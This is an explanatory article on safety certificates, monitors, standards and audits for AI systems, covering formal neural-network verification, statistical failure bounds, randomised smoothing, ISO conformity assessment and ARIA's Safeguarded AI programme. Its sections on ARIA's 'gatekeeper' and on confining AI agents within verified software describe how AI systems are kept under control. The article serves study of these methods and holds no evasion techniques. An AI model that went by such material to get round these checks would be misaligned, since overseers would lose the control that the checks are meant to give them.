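# Safety certificates and monitors in AI standards and audits

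## What are safety certificates and monitors, and how do standards and audits work?

A safety certificate for an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a technical result, such as a mathematical proof or a statistical bound on failures, that a developer offers as evidence that the system is safe in some stated respect. A monitor is a component that observes a system's inputs, reasoning, internal states or actions while it runs, and raises an alarm or intervenes. Both are safety artefacts, meaning technical objects that a developer can give to an outsider, along with their records, as evidence. The outsider works with standards and audits. A standard is a published document of requirements or guidance that people other than its writers can apply. In an audit, somebody gathers information about a product or an organisation and judges how far it meets requirements fixed beforehand.

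Mathematicians, statisticians and assessment bodies use the word "certificate" for different things. A formal certificate is a mathematical proof, checkable by a program, that a model or system has a stated property for every input in a stated set. A statistical certificate is a bound on how often a system fails, inferred from samples and holding with a stated confidence. A certificate of conformity is a document in which an assessment body states that a product or organisation meets a standard or law. A company can hold a certificate of conformity without having a formal or statistical one.

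### One braking network and three certificates

An emergency brake for cars illustrates the difference. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) built SMIRK, an open-source system that brakes when a car is about to hit a pedestrian. It runs only in a driving simulator, and they warn against ever using it in a real vehicle. When the radar finds an object less than four seconds from collision, the software passes the latest camera image to a neural network with about 7.5 million parameters, which looks for a pedestrian. If the network finds one and further checks do not reject the detection, the car brakes at full power.

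Any claim about SMIRK applies only within its operating domain, the set of conditions under which it is meant to work. Borg and colleagues limited that domain to single-lane rural asphalt roads in clear daytime weather with the sun overhead, at speeds up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. They also needed a specification, the exact statement of the property to be proved, tested or monitored. They started with the requirement that SMIRK shall brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent, and then put numbers on it. They defined "imminent" as four seconds and, among other things, required pedestrian recognition to have a miss rate of at most 7% within 50 metres. Some requirements remained loose, such as the one that the component perform as required in every situation the car may meet in its domain.

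Let x₀ be one camera image that shows a pedestrian, and let ε be a small change in brightness. A formal certificate could prove that this network reports a pedestrian for every image in which no pixel differs from the same pixel of x₀ by more than ε. The proof would cover all of these images, which are far too many to test, but no others. It would usually not cover an image of the same pedestrian in fog or a few metres further away, and it would not show whether the brakes work.

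Borg and colleagues did not attempt such a proof because they judged testing to be much more mature for networks of this kind. A proof about the whole car would be harder still, because it needs a mathematical description of how roads and weather turn into camera images. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) says that verification scales only to neural networks of modest size and that realistic sensors are hard to model. A conditional proof can avoid modelling the camera. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) derives assumptions about the network's outputs alone and aims for a non-probabilistic guarantee for the system that holds if the network meets them. Somebody then has to show that the real network does so.

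SMIRK has test data that could be used for a statistical certificate. A team that had no part in developing its network tested it on images the developers had never used. Of 92,592 images within 50 metres, the network missed the pedestrian in 165, or 0.18%. To turn this count into a certificate, a statistician would have to explain how the images represent the conditions of use and state with what confidence the true miss rate lies below a given bound. That would be difficult because the images are frames from scripted scenes, taken ten times a second, and only three human figures appear across all of them. They therefore carry much less information than the same number of independent images would.

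Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, went further with another simulated emergency brake. They describe the car's motion and its controller with equations and divide the possible situations into a finite number of states. For each state, they use labelled data to estimate an interval that should contain the true probability of a detection. A program then searches for the worst case that the intervals allow and computes a lower bound on the probability that the car behaves safely. This bound doesn't account for the chance that the data produced wrong intervals, so they can prove only that their model is conservative "with high probability".

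A certificate of conformity would contain none of this mathematics, only the product, the standard, the scope and an assessment body's signed judgement that the evidence is sufficient. For a product like SMIRK, the standard might be ISO 26262, which covers hazards from malfunctions, or ISO 21448, which covers hazards from a car that works as designed but perceives its surroundings badly. The certificate conveys assurance, but it gives no contractual or legal guarantee by itself, as the International Organization for Standardization notes in its vocabulary of conformity assessment (ISO, 2020).

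### A monitor on the same network

SMIRK also has a monitor, a second neural network that Borg and colleagues trained to compress each camera image and then rebuild it. The network rebuilds images like those in its training data almost exactly but distorts unfamiliar ones. When the average squared error exceeds 0.004, the monitor rejects the image and the car does not brake. This is meant to prevent "ghost braking", in which the car brakes hard for a traffic cone or another object that is not a person.

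| Requirement | Limit | Network alone | Network with monitor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pedestrians detected within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |

The system meets its own limit on false detections only with the monitor, but the monitor also makes it miss pedestrians about eighteen times as often. Borg and colleagues' hazard analysis partly justifies this trade-off, because a driver can still brake for a pedestrian the system has missed but has almost no chance of counteracting a car that brakes for no reason.

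However, the averages don't show where the new misses fell. Across all the images in the independent test, the monitor added 2,762 misses, and by the paper's counts 2,546 of them involved adult men. The only adult man in those images is a construction worker. The monitor's training data included no construction workers, which may be why it treated him as unfamiliar.

### From a law to the evidence

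A proof or test result has no legal effect by itself. A chain of institutions connects the evidence to the law. A law states a requirement in general terms, and a standard makes the requirement specific enough to check. An assessor compares the evidence with the standard, and an accreditation body checks the assessor.

ISO defines conformity assessment as the "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled", and its vocabulary classifies assessments by who carries them out. In a first-party assessment, the provider examines its own product, and the resulting statement is called a declaration. In a second-party assessment, the examiner has an interest in the product as a user, such as a purchaser. In a third-party assessment, the examiner is independent of the provider and has no such interest. ISO uses the word "certification" only for the statement that results from a third-party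 assessment. An outside consultant who works on the company's behalf and under its control still performs a first-party assessment.

SMIRK's published documents contain the kind of discrepancy an assessor looks for. One requirement is that in 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, the system misses a pedestrian in no more than one image, so at most 1% of sequences may fail. Borg and colleagues apply a limit of 3% when they report their results, and the system with its monitor fails in 2.3% of sequences. That is within the limit they apply but too high for the requirement as written. The discrepancy may be only a drafting error, but an assessor who read only the conclusion that the system meets all requirements would have missed it.

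Accreditation is a third party's formal confirmation that an assessment body is competent, impartial and consistent in a particular kind of work. The national accreditation body usually gives it, as ISO's *How to become a certification body* explains. Accreditation is not compulsory, and ISO advises customers that a certifier without it is not necessarily disreputable. A customer who sees a certificate therefore has to find out separately whether anyone has checked the firm that issued it. Global Accreditation Cooperation, the international body above the national ones, took over from the International Accreditation Forum in January 2026.

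Three groups of standards writers matter most for AI. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), both in Geneva, bring together experts from national standards bodies and run a joint subcommittee on AI. The European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, have a joint committee that writes AI standards at the European Commission's request. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which has no official certificate.

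All these documents start out voluntary. They gain legal force when a law refers to them or a contract makes certification a condition of sale. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2026) describes the European Union's procedure. Once the EU cites a harmonised standard in its Official Journal, a product that meets the standard is presumed to conform to the legal requirements that the standard covers. CEN and CENELEC published their first standard for the EU AI Act in July 2026, on how providers of high-risk systems organise and document their quality controls. Anda Bologa of the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) points out that the presumption will apply only once the Commission has formally recognised this standard.

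### Certifying an organisation and certifying a product

A product standard sets requirements for the product itself, such as how far a brake may let a car roll, while a management-system standard sets requirements for an organisation. These cover who is responsible, which risks the organisation assesses, what it writes down and how it corrects mistakes. The best-known AI certificates currently cover management systems.

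They attest conformity with ISO/IEC 42001, which ISO (2023) published in December 2023 for any organisation that provides or uses products containing AI. The organisation must adopt an AI policy, assign roles, assess and treat risks, assess the impact of its systems, keep documents, audit itself and act on what it finds. Danish Standards' *ISO/IEC 42001* describes the standard as a way of managing risks across an organisation "rather than looking at the details of specific AI applications". If SMIRK's makers ran a company, they could seek this certificate. The auditor would ask whether they had a procedure for deciding how many missed pedestrians are acceptable, but the standard would leave the company to decide whether 3.2% is acceptable.

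Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM all have ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, some of them for only part of their AI operations. Such a certificate is evidence that an outside auditor has examined how the company manages AI. That has some value, since an organisation that keeps no record of its risks is unlikely to control them. But Bologa observes that the certificate does not guarantee that ChatGPT answers accurately or that nobody can misuse Claude. Two companies with identical certificates may sell systems that differ greatly in safety, and a buyer cannot tell from the certificates which is safer.

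Private certification bodies, rather than ISO, carry out the audits and issue the certificates. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, governs how they work by adding rules for AI to the general standard for certifiers of management systems (ISO, 2025). The rules cover auditors' technical competence, conflicts of interest, the time an audit must take, and the later audits that keep a certificate valid. Accreditation bodies can use the same document to judge the certifiers. In January 2026 the United Kingdom's accreditation service accredited the British Standards Institution (BSI) to certify against ISO/IEC 42001, the first body accredited under its scheme. Management systems thus have a fairly complete chain of standards, audits and accreditation, all of which concerns how people and organisations work.

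Services that examine a product are newer. *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*, from Biometric Update, reports that BSI now tests finished language-model applications, for instance to check whether their answers are correct, and separately assesses how a company manages the risks of a single product. BSI also offers a pilot assessment of high-risk biometric systems under the AI Act. The pilot only helps companies prepare until the authorities designate BSI as a notified body, an organisation entitled to carry out the Act's third-party assessments. The article advises buyers to ask what an assessor examined, against which requirements, who did the work, and who will recognise the certificate.

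### Safety cases and the gap between evidence and law

Engineers write a safety case when they have to defend a whole system rather than one property of it. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. It breaks a broad claim into smaller ones until each is supported by evidence an assessor can inspect. The argument for SMIRK's recognition component alone draws on 34 items, from data requirements to logs of erroneous behaviour, even though it covers only one pedestrian on an empty road in good weather.

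Legal requirements sit at the broad end of such an argument. Article 15 of the EU AI Act, for example, requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Cars mostly fall under separate rules, but if a regulator asked SMIRK's makers to meet the same requirement, they would offer a count of 165 misses in 92,592 simulated daytime images, or perhaps a proof about small changes to one image. Such evidence is narrower and more exact than the legal requirement, and no calculation can show that it is sufficient. Someone has to argue that the images represent real roads and that the miss rate is low enough, and someone else has to be able to check that argument.

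## What does a formal proof about an AI system establish?

The formal certificate sketched above for SMIRK's pedestrian detector concerns local robustness, which means that small changes to an input do not change the network's decision. Researchers try to prove this property of neural networks more often than any other.

Let f be an image classifier that computes a score for each possible label and picks the label with the highest score. Let x₀ be one image, and let c be the label that the network picks for it. The network is robust at x₀ within distance ε if the following holds:

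for every x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε and every label j other than c: f_c(x) > f_j(x)

This means that the network gives the same label to every image within distance ε of x₀. The distance is usually the largest change in any single pixel. With ε = 1/255, each pixel can become brighter or darker by up to one step on the usual 256-level scale, and all the pixels can change at once in any combination.

*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) uses a slightly different definition, in which the network's outputs may change by at most a small amount δ. This suits a network that outputs a number, such as a steering angle. For a classifier, the two definitions can disagree. A tiny change in the scores can flip the decision when two labels are almost tied, but the scores can change a lot without affecting the decision if one label is far ahead.

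A robust decision can still be wrong. If the network mistakes a pedestrian for a tree in x₀, a robustness proof establishes that it makes the same mistake in every nearby image, so verification researchers usually start from images that the network labels correctly. The proof also covers only the neighbourhood of x₀. The images that a network will receive in use are a small part of all possible images, and Cordeiro and colleagues point out that in most cases this part has no precise mathematical definition. Researchers approximate it with small regions around the images in a dataset, which leaves out any real image outside them.

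Many other specifications have the same form as robustness. They require that whenever an input x satisfies a condition P, the output f(x) satisfies a condition Q. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that f meets such a specification. It either finds a counterexample, an input that satisfies P but whose output violates Q, or establishes that there is none.

### How a verifier reaches an answer

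Take a network with one input x between −1 and 1, two hidden neurons, and the output

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

ReLU stands for rectified linear unit, a function that returns its input if the input is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose the specification is y ≤ 1.5. A person can see that y is the absolute value of x, so it never exceeds 1. Nobody can see such a bound by looking at a network with thousands of neurons, and testing values of x would not prove it, because there are infinitely many.

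Bound propagation computes bounds on each neuron's value, one layer at a time. Since x lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) each lie between 0 and 1. Adding the two upper limits gives y ≤ 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove y ≤ 1.5, because the calculation ignores that both neurons depend on the same x. The first reaches 1 only when x is 1 and the second only when x is −1, so they never reach it together.

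Branch and bound repairs this by splitting the problem into cases:

- If x lies between 0 and 1, then ReLU(−x) is 0 and ReLU(x) is at most 1, so y ≤ 1.
- If x lies between −1 and 0, then ReLU(x) is 0 and ReLU(−x) is at most 1, so y ≤ 1.

The two cases cover every permitted x, so the verifier has proved y ≤ 1.5.

Linear bounds make the split unnecessary here. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) lies on or below the line (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(−x) lies on or below (1 − x)/2. When the verifier adds these bounds, x cancels out, leaving y ≤ 1. Linear bounds take more computation than plain ranges but preserve information about how each neuron depends on the input. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) describes the same trade-off for more elaborate shapes and concludes that such methods work well in practice, even though loose bounds can cause silly errors.

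A verifier can give three answers. It answers "proved" for y ≤ 1.5. It answers "violated" for y ≤ 0.5, since x = 1 gives y = 1. If it used only plain ranges and had no time to split, it would answer "unknown" for y ≤ 1.5, which is not evidence for or against the network. Anyone can confirm a violation by running the network on the counterexample. To rely on "proved", a reader has to either trust the verifier, which may contain errors, or have a separate program check the proof.

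### The collision-avoidance proofs of 2017

Each ReLU neuron is either active, passing its input on, or inactive, returning 0, so splitting a network with n such neurons can produce up to 2ⁿ cases to check. Before 2017, this limited specialised verifiers to very small networks, for example with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) verified networks about ten times as large as earlier methods could handle. The networks came from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. The prototype has 45 networks, each with 300 ReLU neurons. Each network receives five measurements, such as the distance and direction of an approaching aircraft, and gives one of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. A single network has more than 10⁹⁰ combinations of active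 and inactive neurons, too many to check one by one.

Reluplex avoids most case splits by representing each neuron with two variables, one for the value entering the ReLU and one for the value leaving it. It then looks for a counterexample with the simplex method, a standard way to solve systems of linear inequalities. During the search, the two variables may temporarily violate the ReLU rule. The program repairs these violations one by one and splits a neuron into its two cases only when repairs are not enough. Katz and colleagues found that they could ignore many of the neurons.

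Katz and colleagues proved, for instance, that a network always outputs "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away, and never does so when it is close and on a collision course. An engineer learns more from these proofs than from a robustness proof, because they cover whole ranges of distance, angle and speed that the designers chose for their meaning, rather than just the inputs near a few examples. Katz and colleagues also proved robustness around certain inputs.

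The same paper shows that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A computer can check a proposed counterexample quickly, but no known method can quickly decide in every case whether a counterexample exists, and most computer scientists doubt that any method could. The result concerns the worst case and doesn't determine how hard a particular network will be to verify.

In the original ACAS Xu experiments, some properties took seconds to verify, others took days, and some runs never finished. Current verifiers are much faster. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) gave the competing verifiers 116 seconds for each of 186 combinations of an ACAS Xu network and a property. Three verifiers settled all 186, many of them in one to five seconds.

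The verification results were "proved" in 139 cases and "violated" in the other 47, so the prototype lacks the property being checked in about a quarter of the cases. A list of properties that engineers intend a network to have is therefore no evidence that it has them, and an assessor needs the verifier's result for each one.

### What verifiers could prove in 2026

In the annual contest VNN-COMP, the organisers run every verifier on the same problems, using rented computers of equal cost. A correct answer earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 150, and "unknown" earns nothing. The main part of the 2026 contest had 3,373 problems in 24 groups. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them by combining linear bounds with branch and bound, as in the small example above. Its results in seven groups show where verification is difficult.

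| Network | Parameters | Property | Proved | Violated | Open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Collision advisories (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | Right kind of advisory over ranges of distance, angle and speed | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Large image classifier (VGG16) | 138 million | Same label when between one pixel and all pixels change | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Medium-sized image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | Same label under small pixel changes | 127 | 33 | 40 |
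| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Same label when each pixel changes by up to 1/255 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers with binary weights | 0.9–1.8 million | Same label under small pixel changes | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Same class throughout a box around a sentence | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Controllers with a safety function | 1,000–4,000 | Two safety conditions in every state | 6 | 6 | 0 |

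The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to whether a verifier can handle it. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGG16, but it left more than a third of the problems unsolved for transformers with over a thousand times fewer parameters. A neuron adds no difficulty if it stays active, or stays inactive, for every input in the set, because the verifier doesn't have to consider the two cases separately. For one group of problems in the contest, the designers rewrote existing networks to compute exactly the same function with more neurons that switch between active and inactive, and the properties became harder to verify. Some of the VGG16 problems change only a single pixel, which probably leaves most of the network's neurons fixed.

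Transformers are harder to verify for another reason. Unlike ReLU, some of their operations are not made of straight pieces, so a verifier needs looser bounds or more splits. The transformers in the contest have two or three layers and classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. One competitor, ACT, reported proving all 200 transformer properties. Ladner and colleagues reproduce the designers' warning that this set of problems may not reveal a verifier that wrongly answers "proved", because the designers removed most problems with known counterexamples. The 123 from α,β-CROWN is the safer figure. Both figures are for problems that the designers selected to be difficult, leaving out those that a simple method could already prove.

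Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it less accurate. For the contest's hardest group of image classifiers, Kaulen trained networks this way on a standard set of small photographs. One network labels 83.5% of test images correctly, and for 66.0% of the images he could also prove that the label stays correct when each pixel changes by up to 2/255. For changes of up to 8/255, a network with the same design reached only 57.2% accuracy, with proofs for 35.5% of the images. About 5% of the 60,000 proofs attempted across six networks were still undecided after 1,000 seconds each.

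The sentence classifiers come closest to handling language. They identify when a user is asking a chatbot whether it is human, or asking for medical advice. A separate language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which a small network classifies. The designers reworded each sentence in several ways, drew the smallest box containing all the resulting lists, and used verifiers to try to prove that the network puts every point in the box in the same class. The verifiers proved this for 418 boxes and found counterexamples in 662.

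Even a successful proof of this kind establishes little about sentences. It covers every point in the box, but many of those points may not correspond to any sentence, and rewordings with the same meaning may fall outside it. The proof also covers only the small classifier, not the language model that comes before it. Cordeiro and colleagues call the distance between a problem in the world and its numerical representation the "embedding gap", and a proof about the numbers doesn't close it.

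### Adding a model of the world

Even a complete proof about a network's inputs and outputs would not cover what happens after the output. An advisory to turn left prevents a collision only if the aircraft turns fast enough and the other aircraft does not turn the same way. A proof about collisions therefore needs a mathematical model of the aircraft and the air around them.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes a general three-part design for formal proofs about AI systems. A world model describes how the AI system's environment behaves and responds to the system's actions. A safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may be a proof that a forbidden outcome never occurs, or an upper bound on its probability.

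The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of research in the United Kingdom, built a programme on this idea. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's original plan, proposed a "gatekeeper", an AI system that allows another AI system to act only within agreed limits. Three components were to make this possible:

- One set of AI models would work with human experts to write a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world and a specification of safety.
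- A second set would search for proofs that a system meets the specification, and hand them to a proof checker, a simpler program that confirms each step.
- A training procedure would turn a powerful AI model into a network that is easier to verify.

The gatekeeper's main task was to establish an upper bound on the probability that the system's actions have significantly unsafe consequences. If I is the set of all plausible starting conditions, the aim in symbols is:

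for every C in I: P(unsafe outcome | C) ≤ p

Society has to decide how small p should be, which no verifier can do. The key phrase in the proof is "for every". Dalrymple compared such a proof with the usual tests of AI models, in which an evaluator puts a finite list of questions to a model and counts the unsafe answers. Such a test can reveal a danger, but if it reveals none, it gives little confidence about questions that are not on the list, or about untested larger programs that users build the model into.

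A later revision of the plan also accepted methods whose probability estimates become correct only in the limit, provided their training included a deliberate search for failures. This made the plan easier to carry out, but such an estimate is weaker than a proved bound because at any given moment it may be too low, and the mathematics does not show by how much.

### A certificate for a system that keeps moving

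A controller acts repeatedly, so a proof about a single step is not enough, and checking every possible sequence of steps is infeasible. To cover every sequence, engineers define a function that assigns a number to each state of the system and prove that this number changes in a certain way at each step.

Suppose a drone flies between two rows of trees, each 3 metres from its planned path. Every second the controller halves the drone's sideways distance from the path, and then the wind pushes the drone sideways by up to 1 metre. If the drone starts a step within 2 metres of the path, the controller brings it within 1 metre, and the wind can push it back out to at most 2 metres. So a drone that starts within 2 metres of the path stays within 2 metres and never reaches the trees. The function B(s) = |s| − 2, where s is the drone's sideways offset from the path in metres, is a barrier certificate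 for this system. It is at most 0 at the start and positive at the trees, and no step can raise it from 0 or below to a positive value.

The last row of the VNN-COMP table contains problems of this type, in which the function is a neural network. The verifier has to show that, within given limits, the network classifies no forbidden state as safe and no step leads from a state it classifies as safe to one it does not. The six proofs therefore cover behaviour over time, which a robustness proof does not. However, the systems are simple, and two to six numbers describe the state of each.

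When a system's behavior is partly random, a supermartingale certificate can bound the probability that it ever reaches an unsafe state. The certificate is a function of the system's state that is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and does not increase on average from one step to the next. If the function starts at v, the probability is at most v, because a higher probability would require the function's average value to rise above v.

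Suppose that the water in a tank rises by one unit each minute with probability 1/3 and falls by one unit with probability 2/3. The process stops when the tank is empty, and the tank overflows at level 10. Take V(k) = 2ᵏ⁻¹⁰, where k is the level. At level 10 this equals 1. After a rise it doubles and after a fall it halves, so its average after one minute is

(1/3) × 2V + (2/3) × V/2 = V

The average stays the same, as the definition allows. If the tank starts at level 3, the function starts at 2⁻⁷, which proves that the probability of overflow is at most 1/128, or about 0.8%. The proof takes only a few lines and holds however long the process runs. A checker only needs to confirm the one-step calculation. ARIA's gatekeeper was meant to deliver this kind of bound for much more complicated systems, such as an electricity grid.

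### When the world model is wrong

The proof about the tank depends on the water rising with probability 1/3. If the probability is actually 1/2, the chance of an overflow from level 3 is 30%, nearly forty times the certified limit. The proof would still contain no mistakes and a proof checker would accept it, but it would not apply to this tank.

One group of 80 problems in VNN-COMP concerns a neural network that controls a small flying robot, and α,β-CROWN proved a form of stability in 68 of them. The designers replaced the robot's equations of motion with another neural network, which they had trained to imitate the robot's motion, so that ReLU would be the only non-linear function in the problem. The proofs therefore establish only the stability of the imitation. Anyone relying on them for a real robot would have to know how far the imitation can be off, and for which states.

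*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that a world model needs only as much detail as the specification and the setting require, so a proof about overflow can ignore the colour of the tank. Where the truth is uncertain, the model should allow for more than is likely to happen. A guarantee can also rest on several world models or on a probability distribution over them. Dalrymple's plan also requires teams of humans to audit the models, so the modelling language has to be readable for people as well as suitable for proofs.

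Cautious models help with known uncertainties. If the wind might push the drone by up to 1.4 metres per second, the same argument shows that the drone stays within 2.8 metres of its path, which keeps it clear of the trees. But if gusts could push it by 2 metres per second, a drone that is 2 metres off its path could hit a tree one second later, so no proof can show that it is safe. The engineer must then find a better controller or show that such gusts don't occur. Cautious models therefore make some useful systems impossible to certify.

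The advocates' answers are weaker against causes of harm that nobody thought of. A model that covers any wind displacement up to 1.4 metres still leaves out birds, and a human auditor may miss them too. Experts can probably list most of what matters for a water tank or a drone on a fixed route, but the world model for a general-purpose assistant would have to describe what millions of people do with its advice. The answers in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* are therefore convincing for narrow, well-understood settings but much less so for the systems that cause most concern.

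Even a fairly narrow setting takes a lot of work to model. One team in ARIA's programme studied the supply of medicines and interviewed more than 80 people in the industry while building mathematical models of their supply chains.

### ARIA's change of direction

The original plan had three technical areas: tools for modelling and proof, machine learning, and applications. The machine-learning goal was to train a controller for a complex system, prove bounds on its probability of failure, and have it outperform controllers without such proofs. Success would have been the strongest evidence that the gatekeeper design works for AI systems themselves.

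In late 2025 ARIA shifted effort from this part to the tools. It later dropped a planned funding round for applications in physical systems and made cybersecurity the main application, though existing projects were to run to completion. The programme's current page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, gives the speed of AI progress as the reason. The original plan assumed that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, and ARIA now considers that assumption false. It also judges that better tools for all AI systems will achieve more than specialised AI systems built to use those tools.

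ARIA updated its plan for the £59 million programme in May 2026. The programme now aims to provide quantitative guarantees that "AI-produced code, control systems, and models" are correct and fail safely. AI agents are meant to write these products together with the proofs. ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects that test whether this can work for software and hardware in real use, including code that runs on millions of Android phones. ARIA stopped pursuing the machine-learning part of the original design before anyone had tried it at scale, so the change doesn't show that the design was impossible. However, the programme will now produce less evidence about whether anyone can prove an advanced AI model safe.

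### Why software is easier to prove correct than a language model

The new aim is more modest in that it requires proofs only about what an AI system produces, so the system itself can remain opaque. A proof checker examines the program and its proof, so it doesn't matter whether the author was honest, careless or a machine. If an AI agent submits a faulty proof, the checker rejects it and the agent can try again.

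Software also permits exact specifications. A sorting program must return the same items it received, in ascending order. A program that reads files from the internet must never write outside the memory reserved for it. Programmers can state such requirements in a line or two of mathematics. Many of these requirements refer only to the program and the computer, so the proof needs no model of people or weather. There is no comparable definition of a safe answer from a language model. The same explanation of how a lock works may be harmless to give to one reader and useful to a burglar.

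The programmer, human or AI, can also change the program to make it easier to verify. If one part is too complicated, the programmer can divide it into smaller parts, prove each separately and combine the results. A trained network, however, is a single mass of numbers without parts that have a clear purpose. Developers can retrain it to make proofs easier, but the image classifiers in VNN-COMP lost much of their accuracy as the required proofs grew stronger. Those classifiers are also tiny compared with a modern language model, which has billions of parameters.

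Over two months, two researchers at Stony Brook University had an AI coding assistant write Vibecheck, the verifier that came second in VNN-COMP 2026. It settled 3,108 of the 3,373 main problems, and the organisers found no wrong answer among them. That is an impressive test result, but nobody has proved Vibecheck itself correct. ARIA's programme is meant to make such proofs a normal part of AI-written software.

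Verified software can still do the wrong thing if its specification is incomplete. A sorting program that always returns an empty list satisfies the requirement that its output be in ascending order, so the specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input. Proofs about control systems still depend on a world model, as with the water tank, regardless of who wrote the code. One of ARIA's projects aims to confine AI agents within verified software. Such a proof could establish that an agent cannot open any file outside its permitted folder, but not that what it does with the permitted files is harmless.

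## What does a statistical certificate establish?

A statistical certificate gives a bound on a system's failures, with a small, stated chance that the bound is wrong. To produce one, a tester only needs to be able to run the system many times, whereas a formal proof about a neural network usually requires access to its weights.

### Trials without a failure

For the simplest certificate, a tester runs the system n times on independently drawn inputs and sees no failure. If the system fails with probability p on each trial, it gets through all n trials with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester chooses n so that a system this bad would pass at most 5% of the time:

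(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which means n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, this gives 2,995 trials. When p is small, the number of trials is close to 3/p, so a target ten times stricter needs about ten times as many.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials for 95% confidence | Clean trials for 99% confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
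| 1 in 1 million | 3.0 million | 4.6 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3.0 billion | 4.6 billion |

The 95% describes the test rather than the system. A system with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 or worse would pass at most one such test in twenty. If a developer tests twenty versions, each with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. The certificate for that version would look the same as one from a developer who tested only one version, so readers need to know how many versions the developer tested.

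A test can also allow for failures. Ruling out the same rate with at most one failure takes about 4,740 trials, and the tester has to choose this plan before seeing any results. SMIRK's 165 missed pedestrians in 92,592 images would put the true miss rate below 0.21% with 95% confidence if the images were independent, but they are not.

### What testing alone cannot show

Aviation authorities set a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour for the most serious failures of an aircraft system. A tester would need about 3 billion hours without a failure, or roughly 340,000 years, to support that figure with 95% confidence. Running a hundred copies for a year without a failure would only support a bound of about 3.4 failures per million hours, some 3,400 times the limit. If the developer then changes the software, the hours already collected are evidence about the old version.

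Engineers knew about this problem long before they worked with neural networks. Butler and Finelli, working at NASA, found in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that the usual statistical methods require excessive amounts of testing. Reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the decline in failures as programmers fix faults, did not remove that requirement. Littlewood concluded in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the levels of reliability anyone can scientifically justify are "relatively modest".

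Testing alone can therefore support a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, but not one failure in a billion hours. A claim of a much lower rate than the number of trials supports must also rely on something else, such as a proof or an assumption about how failures are distributed. Randomised smoothing combines sampling with a proof, while a method called RoMA combines it with an assumption.

### Randomised smoothing

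In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) build a new classifier g from any image classifier f. To classify an image, g makes many copies of it, adds normally distributed random noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel of each copy, and runs f on each one. It then returns the label that f gave most often.

Let p_A be the probability that f gives a noisy copy the winning label. If p_A is above 1/2, then g gives this label to every image within the distance

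R = σ Φ⁻¹(p_A)

The function Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. It is 0 for a probability of 50% and about 2.33 for 99%, so the certified radius R grows as the vote becomes more lopsided. A more general formula also uses the probability p_B of the runner-up label: R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)). R is a distance, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. A distance of 1 allows one pixel to go from black to white, or 1,000 pixels to change by 8 steps each on the 256-level scale.

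If an attacker changes the image by a distance d, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves by d but still overlaps the old cloud, and the proof relies on this overlap. Cohen and colleagues work out which classifier f would lose the most votes from such a move. That classifier separates the labels by a flat boundary at right angles to the move, and its probability of returning the winning label drops from p_A to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ), which is still above 1/2 as long as d is less than R. For every other f with the same p_A, the probability stays at least as high, so the proof doesn't depend on how f works internally and applies to networks of any size.

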